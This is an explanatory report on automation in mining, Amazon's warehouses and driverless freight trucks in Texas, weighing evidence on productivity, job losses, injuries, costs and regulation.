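The gains from automation are less clear in underground loading. At Kiruna, an iron ore mine in northern Sweden, load-haul-dump loaders scoop up blasted rock, carry it a short way through a tunnel and tip it out. Muhammad Tariq, a doctoral student, compared manual and semi-autonomous loaders there over about 1.4 million loading cycles. According to Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026), neither type was consistently better. The manual machines carried slightly more per load on average, while the semi-autonomous ones were faster in some parts of the mine.

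Kiruna has plenty of digital equipment and experience with automation. Its owner, LKAB, has run driverless trains underground since the 1970s. But trains follow rails, while a loader has to push its bucket into a heap of broken rock that is different each time. Tariq found that geology, the properties of the ore and working practices all affected performance. Satellite signals also don't reach the tunnels. Managers may have sent the machines to different kinds of work, so the comparison can't establish how either would have performed in the other's place. Still, it provides much more evidence than most manufacturers offer, and it doesn't support the claim that automating loaders generally raises productivity. Open-pit mines divide the work similarly, with driverless trucks waiting beside shovels that people still operate.

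### Predicted and actual job losses

Before driverless trucks were common, the University of Queensland's Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining estimated that machines could take over half the jobs inside an open pit, which might cut employment at the whole site by about 34%. *Remote mining operations* (Jack and Chappell, 2013) used this estimate to model the effects on two Pilbara towns. Brereton and colleagues at the same centre still thought a net loss of mining jobs unlikely, because the industry was growing. They warned that growth might hide the effects on mining regions for some years, and that slower growth could magnify them.

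Haslam McKenzie (2023), in *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force*, used census data and research by Storey, and concluded that automation had made almost no net difference to employment or population in Australian mining communities in its first decade. Production kept rising and labour was scarce, so companies usually moved displaced workers into other roles. Unions initially worried about job losses, but their response was mild.

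This doesn't disprove the estimate of 34%, which was for a single site. A mine that needs 34% less labour per tonne must raise output by about half to employ as many people as before. The census is also imperfect evidence, because by 2021 pandemic travel restrictions had led some people who normally commuted by air to live in mining towns. That would have raised the towns' populations regardless of the trucks.

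Census data also exclude people whom mines never hired. Running Australia's 1,024 autonomous trucks around the clock with human drivers would take about 5,000 people, at five drivers per truck. Some of the trucks may still have drivers, and others replaced people who found different work at the mine. But the figure gives a rough sense of how much hiring mines could have avoided while the census total stayed stable.

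Dismissals became more visible in 2026. In August BHP told staff at Mining Area C, a large Pilbara mine, that it would make some roles redundant as driverless trucks moved into the last part of the site. In *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine*, Rauso reported an industry estimate that up to about 10% of the mine's 1,596 workers could lose their roles, including any who might move to other jobs at BHP. The company said it would give priority to finding new roles for affected workers. The estimate is far below 34%, but driverless trucks were already running elsewhere on the site, so it doesn't measure the effect of automating the whole mine.

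BHP made these cuts while producing a record 265 million tonnes of iron ore a year, and it expected to produce as much as 298 million the next year. Evidently, rising output no longer meant that every displaced driver could get a job at the same mine. The company had also made up to two dozen trainers and other staff redundant at its FutureFit Academy in Perth, which trains people for mining trades.

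In October BHP announced about 300 more job cuts across four Pilbara mines, roughly 2% of the mines' workforce. Weaker iron ore prices and higher fuel and shipping costs were squeezing its margins, according to MiningMX's *BHP to cut 300 iron ore jobs in Australia as costs mount* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *BHP to cut 300 Pilbara iron ore jobs* (2026), a report hostile to both the company and the unions, notes that the 300 may include the August redundancies. Rio Tinto's Pilbara workforce had already shrunk by about 500 in 2024, according to Mining Day's *BHP chops 100 local jobs*, in a year when the company's costs rose sharply. Only the August cuts have a clear link to driverless trucks. Automation may have helped the companies manage with fewer people in the other cases, but the published figures aren't enough to separate its effect from that of prices and costs.

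### Who moved to the control rooms

Rio Tinto supervises its trucks, trains and drills from an operations centre near Perth Airport, more than 1,500 kilometres from the mines. Staff there also control processing plants and port equipment, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Perth and Brisbane have gained the most from such centres, because companies want specialists who prefer to live in a city.

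Former drivers hold some of the new jobs. BHP said in 2019 that more than half of the control team for Jimblebar had once operated heavy vehicles. Researchers reported in 2018 that less than 10% of staff at BHP's Brisbane centre had transferred from mines in the coalfields. Haslam McKenzie cites both figures. They measure different things, since a former driver could have come from another company or already lived in the city, but the Brisbane figure suggests that a new control room may provide few jobs for people at the mine. Newmont retrained many drivers and drill operators at its Boddington gold mine in Western Australia to supervise machines from a control room, though some employees chose to leave instead.

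Aboriginal workers were especially vulnerable. Brereton and colleagues found that more than half of those in mining had manual or semi-skilled jobs such as truck driving. Many lacked the qualifications for the new jobs and lived far from the cities where those jobs would be based. Some land agreements oblige mining companies to offer work to local Aboriginal people, and driving was one of the main jobs open to people without qualifications.

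The location of the control room could matter more to the towns than the number of trucks. In Jack and Chappell's model, the towns gained residents and jobs only in scenarios where companies put the control room in town. This is technically possible. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes a shovel operator at China's Heidaigou mine who moved from a dusty cabin to an office near the pit. In Australia, however, many miners already lived in Perth or Brisbane and flew to work, so their wages were leaving the region before the trucks became driverless. Haslam McKenzie expects larger centres such as Karratha to change little. Small inland towns such as Newman are more vulnerable, though she points out that a mine closure or a fall in prices could hurt them just as much.

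Countries that host foreign-owned mines can lose both wages and taxes to automation. IISD's *Automation at mines will have significant impact on jobs, tax revenues* (2016) summarises a study of one mine in a rich country and one in a lower-middle-income country. The researchers used each mine's spending records to calculate what would happen if it cut its workforce by 30, 50 or 70%.

| Effect of cutting 30 to 70% of jobs | Rich country | Lower-middle-income country |
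|---|---|---|
| Fall in tax revenue linked to the mine | 25 to 58% | 6 to 15% |
| Fall in national GDP | Negligible | Just under 2% to just under 4% |

Tax revenue fell further in the rich country because wages were higher and income tax made up more of what the government collected. The poorer country lost a larger share of its GDP, presumably because mining was a bigger part of its economy. These are calculations for two mines, and the assumed job cuts are much larger than any found in Australian census data. A government might recover some of the money through company tax if automation raised profits.

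Low wages should delay such job losses, and the researchers expected rich countries to lose jobs sooner. But by 2022, mines in Zambia, Mali, Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had already installed automated or semi-automated equipment of some kind, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The poorer country's mine in the IISD study bought only 21% of its goods and services locally, compared with 91% at the rich country's mine, so local purchases could do little to make up for lost wages.

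## Robots in Amazon's warehouses

A warehouse is a controlled site, like an open-pit mine, but a haul truck carries much the same rock all day, while a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products. By October 2026 the company had more than a million robots, most of which carry things from place to place. Only a few thousand were arms that can pick up a product or a parcel, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business.

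### An item's route through the building

Goods arrive in plastic boxes, and the first job is stowing, or putting each item on a shelf. The shelves are fabric towers called pods, divided into small compartments with elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) at Amazon put the number of items that people stow by hand at more than 14 billion a year. They built a robot to take over part of this job. At the robot's station, a person still takes each item out of its box, checks it for damage, holds back unsuitable goods such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots.

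A low, flat robot called Hercules drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it into storage. Amazon scatters its stock over the pods almost at random, so that several stations seldom need the same pod at once. When a customer orders something, a robot brings a pod holding it to a picking station, where a person usually takes the item out. People still do this because the compartments are crowded and the next item could be anything from a paperback to a bottle of shampoo. Some newer systems bring workers boxes instead of pods, at a height between their thighs and chest. After the worker takes the ordered items, a robotic arm called Sparrow combines the leftover stock so that full boxes go back into storage.

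Packing is partly automated. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a site in Kent that can handle more than a million items a day and has both packaging machines and workstations for staff. Sorting is easier to automate than picking because machines can treat a shirt and a bottle of detergent alike once they are in similar boxes. An arm called Robin lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups and puts them on small mobile robots. A manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, estimated that one Robin does the work of two to seven people, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026). Staff there deal with damaged goods, wrong labels and jammed machines.

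Other robots move the sorted parcels towards the trucks. BTW Media describes Proteus, which pulls wheeled carts through areas where people also walk, and Cardinal, an arm for heavier parcels. People still load the trucks at Tracy, because the job requires fitting boxes of many sizes together without wasting space. Amazon is looking into automating the loading too.

The robots have also created some tasks. Fortune (2024) describes a visit to one site where a worker used a joystick to move a shelf-carrying robot that had stopped working properly.

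### Why shelves were easier than shampoo

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Until then its pickers had walked between the shelves, but Kiva's machines brought the shelves to them. These robots follow markers on the floor and lift standard pods, and they need no information about what the pods contain. People continued to do all the gripping, which is hard to automate. Later improvements made moving the shelves cheaper and faster. The Hercules robot is about 20 centimetres tall, a third less than its predecessor, which leaves more room for stock above it. According to The Independent, an AI system called DeepFleet that coordinates the robots' routes has cut their travel time by an estimated 10%.

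A picking robot has to find the right object, even if other things cover it, grip it without damaging it, and pull it out without dragging its neighbours along. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 26 teams that had built robots to take items from a warehouse shelf. It concluded that robotics was ready for people to start exploring how to automate simple warehouse tasks, which was still a long way from running a warehouse. Amazon's contests used only tens of products. In a real warehouse, new products arrive continually, and the robot has only approximate data on their weight and size.

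Amazon's picking robots started with parcels. Engineers initially gave one robot, Robin, rules such as taking the biggest or highest parcel in the pile, but the highest parcel might be a box buried under others with only one corner sticking out. They then used records of earlier picks to train software to predict which grip was most likely to work. In a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut failures by nearly a fifth. Each failure can cause a delay or require a person to step in.

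Vulcan, which Amazon presented in 2025, works inside the crowded pods. Engineers normally program industrial arms to touch only their target, but Vulcan has to push other objects aside, so it has sensors that measure how hard it is pressing. Amazon compares its stowing tool to "a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener". A thin metal plank slides items over to make a gap, and a pair of paddles holds the new item and feeds it into the gap on small conveyor belts. Before the plank moves anything, software trained to ignore the elastic bands uses camera images to estimate how much room it could make. For picking, Vulcan uses a different tool with a suction cup and a camera.

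Hudson and colleagues designed the stowing robot to handle 80% of items at 300 an hour, or one every 12 seconds. It has stowed more than 500,000 items in one warehouse, and they report that it packs as densely and as fast as people do. A pod with no suitable gap wastes at least another 12 seconds, so the software that matches items to gaps matters as much as the arm.

Picking has been less reliable. Between January and March 2025, Amazon's software selected 6,561 requests as suitable for Vulcan and sent the pods to Vulcan's stations, according to a 虎嗅网 report on a paper by the picking team.

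| Stage | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to take the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot succeeded | 4,690 | 71.5% |

When Vulcan attempted a pick, it succeeded 90.9% of the time. But in about 19% of requests it made no attempt because it couldn't move the bands or find a safe grip, and another robot had to carry the pod to a person. Out of every 100 requests, Vulcan saved a person up to 72 picks and created up to 28 extra journeys, which can cause congestion. These results are from an early installation, so the success rate may well have improved since.

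Amazon therefore gives Vulcan mainly the highest and lowest compartments. Workers need a ladder to reach the top ones, which are about 2.4 metres up. People still pick from the middle compartments and handle the difficult items. This division spares workers some awkward reaching but leaves many picking jobs in place. Hogg (2025) reported in May that Vulcan was working in Spokane, in the United States, and on trial in Hamburg, with more installations planned for 2026. By October 2026, Dresser expected wider use in 2027. Amazon also expected to more than double its number of robot arms during 2026.

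Amazon stopped using its Blue Jay robot within five months of announcing it in October 2025. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described a set of arms that could pick, stow and consolidate goods at one station instead of three. Blue Jay could already handle about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores, and engineers had developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more for earlier systems. On 25 February 2026 Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology. It gave no reason. The announcement included no figures on speed, reliability or cost, any of which could make a robot impractical even if it can grip most products.

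### Plans to hire fewer people

In October 2025 The New York Times described internal Amazon documents about replacing warehouse labour with robots. Robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033. The shorter-term plan would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The documents also included a goal of automating 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents reflected the view of one team.

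That may be true, and a planning document isn't a decision, but its aim is close to what Amazon's executives say in public. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, said in 2025 that the company wanted to eliminate "every menial, mundane, and repetitive job out there". He added that it would never run out of other work for its employees. Picking and stowing, the work Vulcan does, are two of the most common roles in Amazon's warehouses (Fortune, 2025).

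Robots already assist with about 75% of Amazon's deliveries, according to The Independent, but this is a different measure from the 75% aim in the documents. A delivery counts as assisted if a robot carried the shelf, even if people stowed, picked, packed and loaded the item. Meeting the aim would require machines to take over far more of that work.

If Amazon saved 30 cents on each of the 14 billion items that people stow each year, it would save $4.2 billion annually. The US figure could be quite different, since the 14 billion may include items stowed in other countries. The 160,000 avoided hires equal about 13% of Amazon's US workforce of almost 1.2 million.

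### How a company can avoid hiring without shrinking

These plans are to avoid hiring, so their effect would not show up in a count of dismissals. Suppose a company handles a million parcels a day with 10,000 workers. If its output doubles over ten years while machines halve the labour each parcel needs, it will still need 10,000 workers, rather than the 20,000 it would have needed without the machines.

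| | Parcels a day | Parcels per worker | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Output doubles, no new machines | 2 million | 100 | 20,000 |
| Output doubles, labour per parcel halves | 2 million | 200 | 10,000 |
| Output rises by half, labour per parcel halves | 1.5 million | 200 | 7,500 |

The company has doubled its output with the machines and still employs 10,000 people, without dismissing anyone. It would have needed 20,000 people without the machines, so it has avoided 10,000 hires. Its recruitment may also look normal, because if 3,000 workers leave every year, it still advertises 3,000 jobs to replace them. The people who would have worked in a second warehouse lose out, but they have no way of knowing it.

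If output rises by only half, the company needs 2,500 fewer workers. It could make that reduction within a year by leaving most vacancies unfilled, again without dismissing anyone.

The estimate of 10,000 avoided hires assumes that output would have doubled even without the machines. But the machines may have attracted some of the extra orders by making delivery cheaper. If output would have grown by only 50 percent without them, the company would have needed 15,000 workers, and the machines prevented 5,000 hires. The figure of 160,000 is similarly uncertain because it depends on how much Amazon's planners expected sales to grow.

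### What had happened by late 2026

Amazon's workforce has stayed roughly level while its robot fleet has grown. It employed more than 1.5 million people worldwide in October 2024, and 1.56 million when it deployed its millionth robot in 2025. It then expected to have as many robots as people in its warehouses by the end of 2026. Amazon again reported more than 1.5 million employees in its annual report for 2025, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Koetsier's *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (November 2026) put the fleet at "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million", with about as many operations employees. If the higher figure is right, Amazon has roughly met its expectation.

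This is what one would expect if Amazon were avoiding hiring, but it doesn't prove that it is. Level headcount means that labour per parcel has fallen only if output has risen. Settling the question would require yearly totals of items handled and hours worked in the warehouses. Company-wide headcount is a poor substitute because it includes office staff, and it also can't show whether Amazon is on course to avoid 160,000 hires in the United States.

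Stenlund reports that Amazon's newer, more automated centres are about 25% more productive and have about 30% more skilled jobs in areas such as engineering and maintenance. If productivity means parcels per worker, labour per parcel falls by 20%, and a company would have to handle 25% more parcels to keep all its workers. The halving in the example would need much bigger gains, in old buildings as well as new ones.

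The Tracy warehouse now employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, an increase Amazon attributes to rising demand. Tracy shows that a warehouse can add robots and staff at the same time, but it was new, and new warehouses take time to reach capacity. Some of its orders might otherwise have gone to older sites that employ more people per parcel. If the robots at Tracy reduced hiring, the missing jobs would have been at those older sites or at a warehouse that Amazon never built.

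Amazon may next automate its delivery stations, where staff load parcels into vans for the last part of the journey. *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) covers a Business Insider report from August 2026 on an internal plan called Project Tetromino. The stations could use storage trays from the startup Boxbot that put parcels in the right order for loading. Amazon denied the report's figures. Like the documents from 2025, the plan shows what some people at Amazon were considering, but it is weak evidence of how many stations Amazon will build or how many jobs they would replace.

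### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Robots also affect the people who keep their jobs. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. The journal ILR Review published the research in 2025. The data covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

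The researchers classed an injury as severe if the worker missed work, for example after a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as many sprains and strains, might put someone on lighter duties but caused no absence. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, so the effect on total injuries depends on the mix of the two before robots arrive. A warehouse with four of each per 100 workers would go from eight injuries to about 9.5, while one with six severe and two non-severe would drop to about seven.

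The explanation seems to be that robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, and left people to repeat a few movements quickly. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items as those elsewhere, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries rose most during busy periods such as the winter holidays, which also suggests that pace was a cause. But Amazon didn't assign robots to warehouses at random, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the gap. The data also end before Amazon introduced Vulcan, which might reduce strains from reaching and bending.

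An earlier comparison gave a very different result. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, calculated that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than its other sites, according to OnLabor. The coalition may have counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, whereas the university researchers counted them as non-severe. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, because the injuries that increased were strains of this kind.

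Amazon's injury rate has since fallen. Koetsier reports a 43% drop in recordable incidents over six years. The coalition's own analysis, *Failure to Deliver* (Strategic Organizing Center, 2025), found that the rate of all recorded injuries fell from 7.9 per 100 full-time workers in 2021 to 6.0 in 2024. It also found that the 2024 rate at Amazon's warehouses was 66% higher than at other companies' warehouses. None of these figures isolates the effect of robots, since Amazon could have changed its training, work rates or equipment in the same years.

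### How far Amazon represents other warehouses

Amazon owns far more robots than a typical warehouse company could. Suppliers sold about 117,000 professional robots for transport and logistics worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Amazon's fleet equals more than eight years of sales at that rate. Sales of all professional service robots grew by 24% that year to almost 250,000, and transport and logistics robots made up nearly half of them. A country's robot density includes industrial robots but not service robots, so it would leave out most of Amazon's fleet.

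These sales figures are incomplete. For its previous report, the IFR used a sample of 294 suppliers and didn't scale the results up to the whole industry, according to The Green Sheet. The IFR also strongly discouraged comparing one year's report with another's, so the rise from 102,900 logistics robots in the report for 2024 to 117,000 in the next is only a rough sign of growth. Of the robots sold in 2024, around 81,800 moved goods within sites, according to *Sales of mobile robots in intralogistics are increasing worldwide* (2025). Like Amazon, other companies seem to be automating carrying before picking.

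Small warehouses rarely have enough orders to justify rebuilding around robots, and small firms generally use less AI too. But they may be able to use robots without rebuilding. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a survey of research, describes mobile robots that accompany pickers along ordinary shelves and take the collected goods back. Firms can also rent robots to avoid the purchase price. The IFR reports that robot rental in logistics grew by 42% in 2024, though most suppliers' business was still in sales. The federation doesn't break this down by size of customer, so the growth is weak evidence that small firms are renting.

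A small warehouse may even have an advantage in picking. According to the same survey, a mobile robot called Toru can replace human pickers if the range of goods is narrow, as with shoeboxes. Toru would be of little use with a pod full of loose clothes and bottles. A shoe distributor could therefore automate its picking before Amazon does, provided it ships enough shoes to keep the robot in regular use.

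## Driverless freight trucks on Texas highways

In April 2025 Aurora, a self-driving technology company based in Pittsburgh, began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston in heavy trucks that drove themselves. Unlike a mine's haul roads, Interstate 45 is open to the public, so Aurora's trucks have to share it with ordinary traffic. By late 2026 the company was expanding quickly, but from a very small base compared with the roughly two million heavy truck drivers in the United States.

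### Aurora's service in late 2026

Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles in autumn 2025, when it added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. By early 2026 it had ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and its trucks could drive at night and in fog, as *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reports. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts the total at 440,000 miles by June.

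The fleet that drove these miles was small. Aurora expected to have ten driverless trucks operating at the end of 2025, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). It planned to have 200 by the end of 2026, and said in July that customers had reserved all that capacity. Its customers are mostly trucking companies, such as Werner and Hirschbach. Hirschbach has signed a preliminary agreement to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028.

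Some of Aurora's "driverless" trucks have carried a person in the cab. Within weeks of the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though the software still did the driving. Aurora (2025) then announced that it would start hauling freight without a "partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026, using a new fleet of International trucks. These entered commercial service in late July. Aurora (2026) described them as running "without a person behind the wheel". Someone could still have been sitting elsewhere in the cab, although the new fleet was meant to run without observers. Most of the 440,000 miles were driven before the new trucks entered service, so probably with a person on board.

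Aurora reports no collisions attributable to its system. That is encouraging, but 440,000 miles is too short a distance to show that the trucks are safer than human drivers. American heavy trucks are involved in about half a million police-reported crashes a year over some 330 billion miles, or 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, trucks with human drivers would average 0.66 crashes over Aurora's distance and would have about an even chance of having none. Aurora's claim also leaves out collisions that other drivers caused, which the national figures include. Fatal crashes occur fewer than twice per 100 million truck miles, so comparing their rates would take several years even with 200 trucks running constantly.

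### What a driverless mile costs

CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) describes two ways Aurora sells its system. In the first, Aurora controls and insures the truck and aims to charge more than $2 a mile for moving the load. In the second, the haulier buys and manages the truck and pays a subscription of more than 85 cents a mile for the driving system. Aurora plans to move customers towards the subscription from 2027.

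The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body, put drivers' pay and benefits at about $1 a mile in 2024. Federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, and a long-haul driver commonly covers around 100,000 miles a year. A driverless truck can keep going, and Werner's Aurora trucks averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*. At that rate, a truck would cover over 200,000 miles a year. The subscription would cost at least $170,000 for 200,000 miles, compared with about $200,000 for two drivers.

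Other costs, such as inspections, roadside help and drivers for the local trips at either end, could cancel out the $30,000 saving. A trucking company may gain more from having one truck do the work of two. The 600-mile trip to El Paso takes about 11 hours at 55 miles an hour, so one driver can barely finish it within a legal shift, while a driverless truck can refuel and head back.

The prices are also a poor guide to what the service costs Aurora, which lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Aurora expects its new equipment, designed to last a million miles, to cost half as much as the old. If that cost doesn't fall as expected, the company will have to raise its prices or rely on investors for longer.

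A trucking company needs very little digital technology of its own to use either service, because Aurora has already built the maps, sensors and software.

### Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin

Aurora's competitor Kodiak began with easier roads. In December 2024 it started running trucks with no one in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico. The trucks travel at low speed on private roads that other oilfield vehicles also use, but oil companies control access. By the end of September 2026 Atlas had 37 of the trucks, which had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Aurora's 440,000 miles would take about 7,300 hours at 60 miles an hour, so Kodiak had roughly eight times as much driverless experience in hours.

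This experience did not let Kodiak move straight to the highway. Kodiak AI (2026) says it uses the same AI architecture everywhere but prepares a separate safety case for each environment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can operate safely under defined conditions. Evidence that a truck can stop for an oilfield pickup at low speed doesn't show that it can cope with a car cutting in at 70 miles an hour.

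Kodiak reports that the share of claims and evidence in its highway safety case that is materially complete rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% in August and 99% at the end of October. The figure measures completed paperwork and testing, not how much of the danger has been removed. In September the company's trucks on Interstate 45 still carried a safety observer, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). They had not yet made their driverless highway debut on 1 December, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

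IKEA is to be the first customer, with five trucks on a 219-mile stretch between Dallas and Houston. Kodiak also has a binding agreement to equip 75 trucks for the haulier DTL Transport. Kodiak aims to have 200 trucks working without anyone aboard by the end of 2027 and 5,000 by the end of 2029, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $3 million and an operating loss of $50.4 million, so the larger target depends on raising money as well as engineering.

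### Why highways come before city streets

Like driverless haul trucks in mines, self-driving highway trucks use a detailed map, radar and lidar. They also have cameras, and their software has to predict where nearby vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds and choose a path that avoids them.

High speed makes one part of this harder, because a heavy truck takes a long way to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

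At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels 29 metres a second. If it takes one second to detect a stationary car and apply its air brakes, then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it covers 29 metres before the brakes act and 29² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 140 metres, while braking. The table compares this stopping distance with those on a wet road, where the truck slows by only 2 metres per second every second, and on a city street.

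| Speed and road | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph, dry | 29 m | 140 m | 169 m |
| 65 mph, wet | 29 m | 210 m | 239 m |
| 30 mph, dry | 13 m | 30 m | 43 m |

A person who took 2.5 seconds to react would need 213 metres to stop on the dry highway. Aurora claims its sensors have a range of more than four American football fields, or about 370 metres. On the wet road, that would leave a truck 131 metres to spare, giving its software 4.5 seconds to identify a dark shape ahead as a shadow, a strip of tyre or a stopped car before it had to brake. That time matters because braking hard for a shadow could cause a crash behind the truck.

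A truck needs less sensor range in the city than on a highway, but extra range often doesn't help there because hazards are hidden from view. Even good lidar can't detect a child behind a parked van 15 metres ahead until the child steps out. Cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming cars turning across the truck's path can move in many directions, and a long trailer may swing into the next lane at a corner. On a highway, traffic in each direction has its own carriageway, pedestrians are rare, and other drivers mostly stay in lane, change lane, merge or brake. Roadworks, debris and sudden cut-ins still cause difficulties, but the software has far fewer kinds of behaviour to predict.

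Because nobody is in the cab to take over, the truck also needs backups for essential parts such as the computer, steering, brakes and power supply, so that it can stop safely if one fails. Aurora therefore depends on truck manufacturers and could not simply attach sensors to any vehicle. A highway usually has a shoulder where the truck can stop, though roadworks can remove it for miles. On a narrow street, stopping might block an ambulance.

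### People at both ends of the route

These differences suggest a division of labour known as the transfer-hub model. A local driver takes a loaded trailer from the warehouse to a yard beside the highway, where staff attach it to a driverless truck. The truck hauls it to another yard hundreds of miles away, and a second local driver delivers it. IKEA's planned service is similar, since the 219 driverless miles are only part of the route from its distribution centre in Baytown, near Houston, to its store in Frisco, near Dallas.

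Transfer hubs save much more labour on long trips. Suppose driving the two ends of a trip takes two hours in total, and exchanging trailers at the hubs adds an hour of human work. If the highway leg takes ten hours, hubs cut human work from 12 hours to three, or by 75%. If it takes only two hours, they cut human work from four hours to three, and the saving may not cover the cost of the yards.

Hubs would also change where drivers work and what they earn. Local drivers can sleep at home, which many long-haul drivers would welcome. But the sociologist Steve Viscelli, who once drove trucks, warned in *Driverless?* (2018) that many of the new local jobs could be poorly paid, like much of the work of hauling containers to and from ports. Drivers in small towns far from any hub might not be able to take these jobs.

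### How many driving jobs it could affect

Published estimates of the jobs at risk range from about 300,000 to several million. Viscelli counted about 294,000 American long-distance jobs in the kinds of trucking that suit hubs best. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, estimated 300,000 to 400,000, noting that official counts of truck drivers include many people who drive locally or spend much of their time on other tasks. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, considered the whole occupation in the United States and Europe in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) and calculated that up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million drivers could become redundant by 2030.

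| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | US long-distance work suited to hubs | About 294,000 jobs |
| Gittleman and Monaco | US long-haul driving | 300,000 to 400,000 jobs |
| Mohan and Vaishnav | US long-haul driving hours, with hubs | 10% to 94% of hours |
| International Transport Forum | All truck drivers in the US and Europe by 2030 | Up to 4.4 million jobs |

How much long-haul trucking automation could take over depends on where the trucks can operate and in what weather. *Impact of Automation on Long Haul Trucking Operator-Hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) used a government survey of freight shipments to calculate the hours that highway automation could replace. Automated trucks could take over up to 10% of long-haul hours if they worked only in the southern states where companies were testing them, and up to 94% if they worked everywhere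 and in all weather. The paper also found that extra short-haul work was unlikely to make up for the lost hours.

All four are estimates of exposure or of what might happen under an assumed rate of adoption. The forecast of 4.4 million for 2030 now looks far too high, given that Aurora and Kodiak together aimed for only a few hundred trucks in 2026. The lower estimates are a better guide to American jobs in the next decade because they match the work companies are trying to automate. If they are right, about one in six heavy truck driving jobs would still be lost.

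### Where the rules allow it

A 2017 Texas law made an early start possible by letting companies run vehicles with no human driver if they met conditions on insurance, data recording and obeying traffic law. Since 2026, companies have also needed state authorisation. The state's busy freight routes, long distances and light snowfall also help explain why companies went there.

California kept driverless trucks weighing more than about 4.5 tonnes off its roads until 2026. An Aurora truck could in principle cross Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, but couldn't continue to Los Angeles and the country's largest container ports. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the state began permitting companies to test heavy autonomous trucks in August, and that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first approved. Companies have to begin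 with a driver aboard. The Teamsters, a union representing many drivers, sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules. Kodiak nevertheless started carrying freight between Fresno and Los Angeles within weeks.

Some federal rules assume that every truck has a driver. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to set out reflective triangles or flares on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. Aurora and the robotaxi company Waymo asked permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and the federal regulator refused in December 2024. Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the regulator granted a temporary waiver. The rule could have forced a company to send someone to every stopped truck, which would be cheap on one busy route but expensive across a continent. Electronic logbooks also needed changes. In December 2026 the fleet software company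 Samsara introduced a way to record autonomous stretches without counting them as a driver's hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

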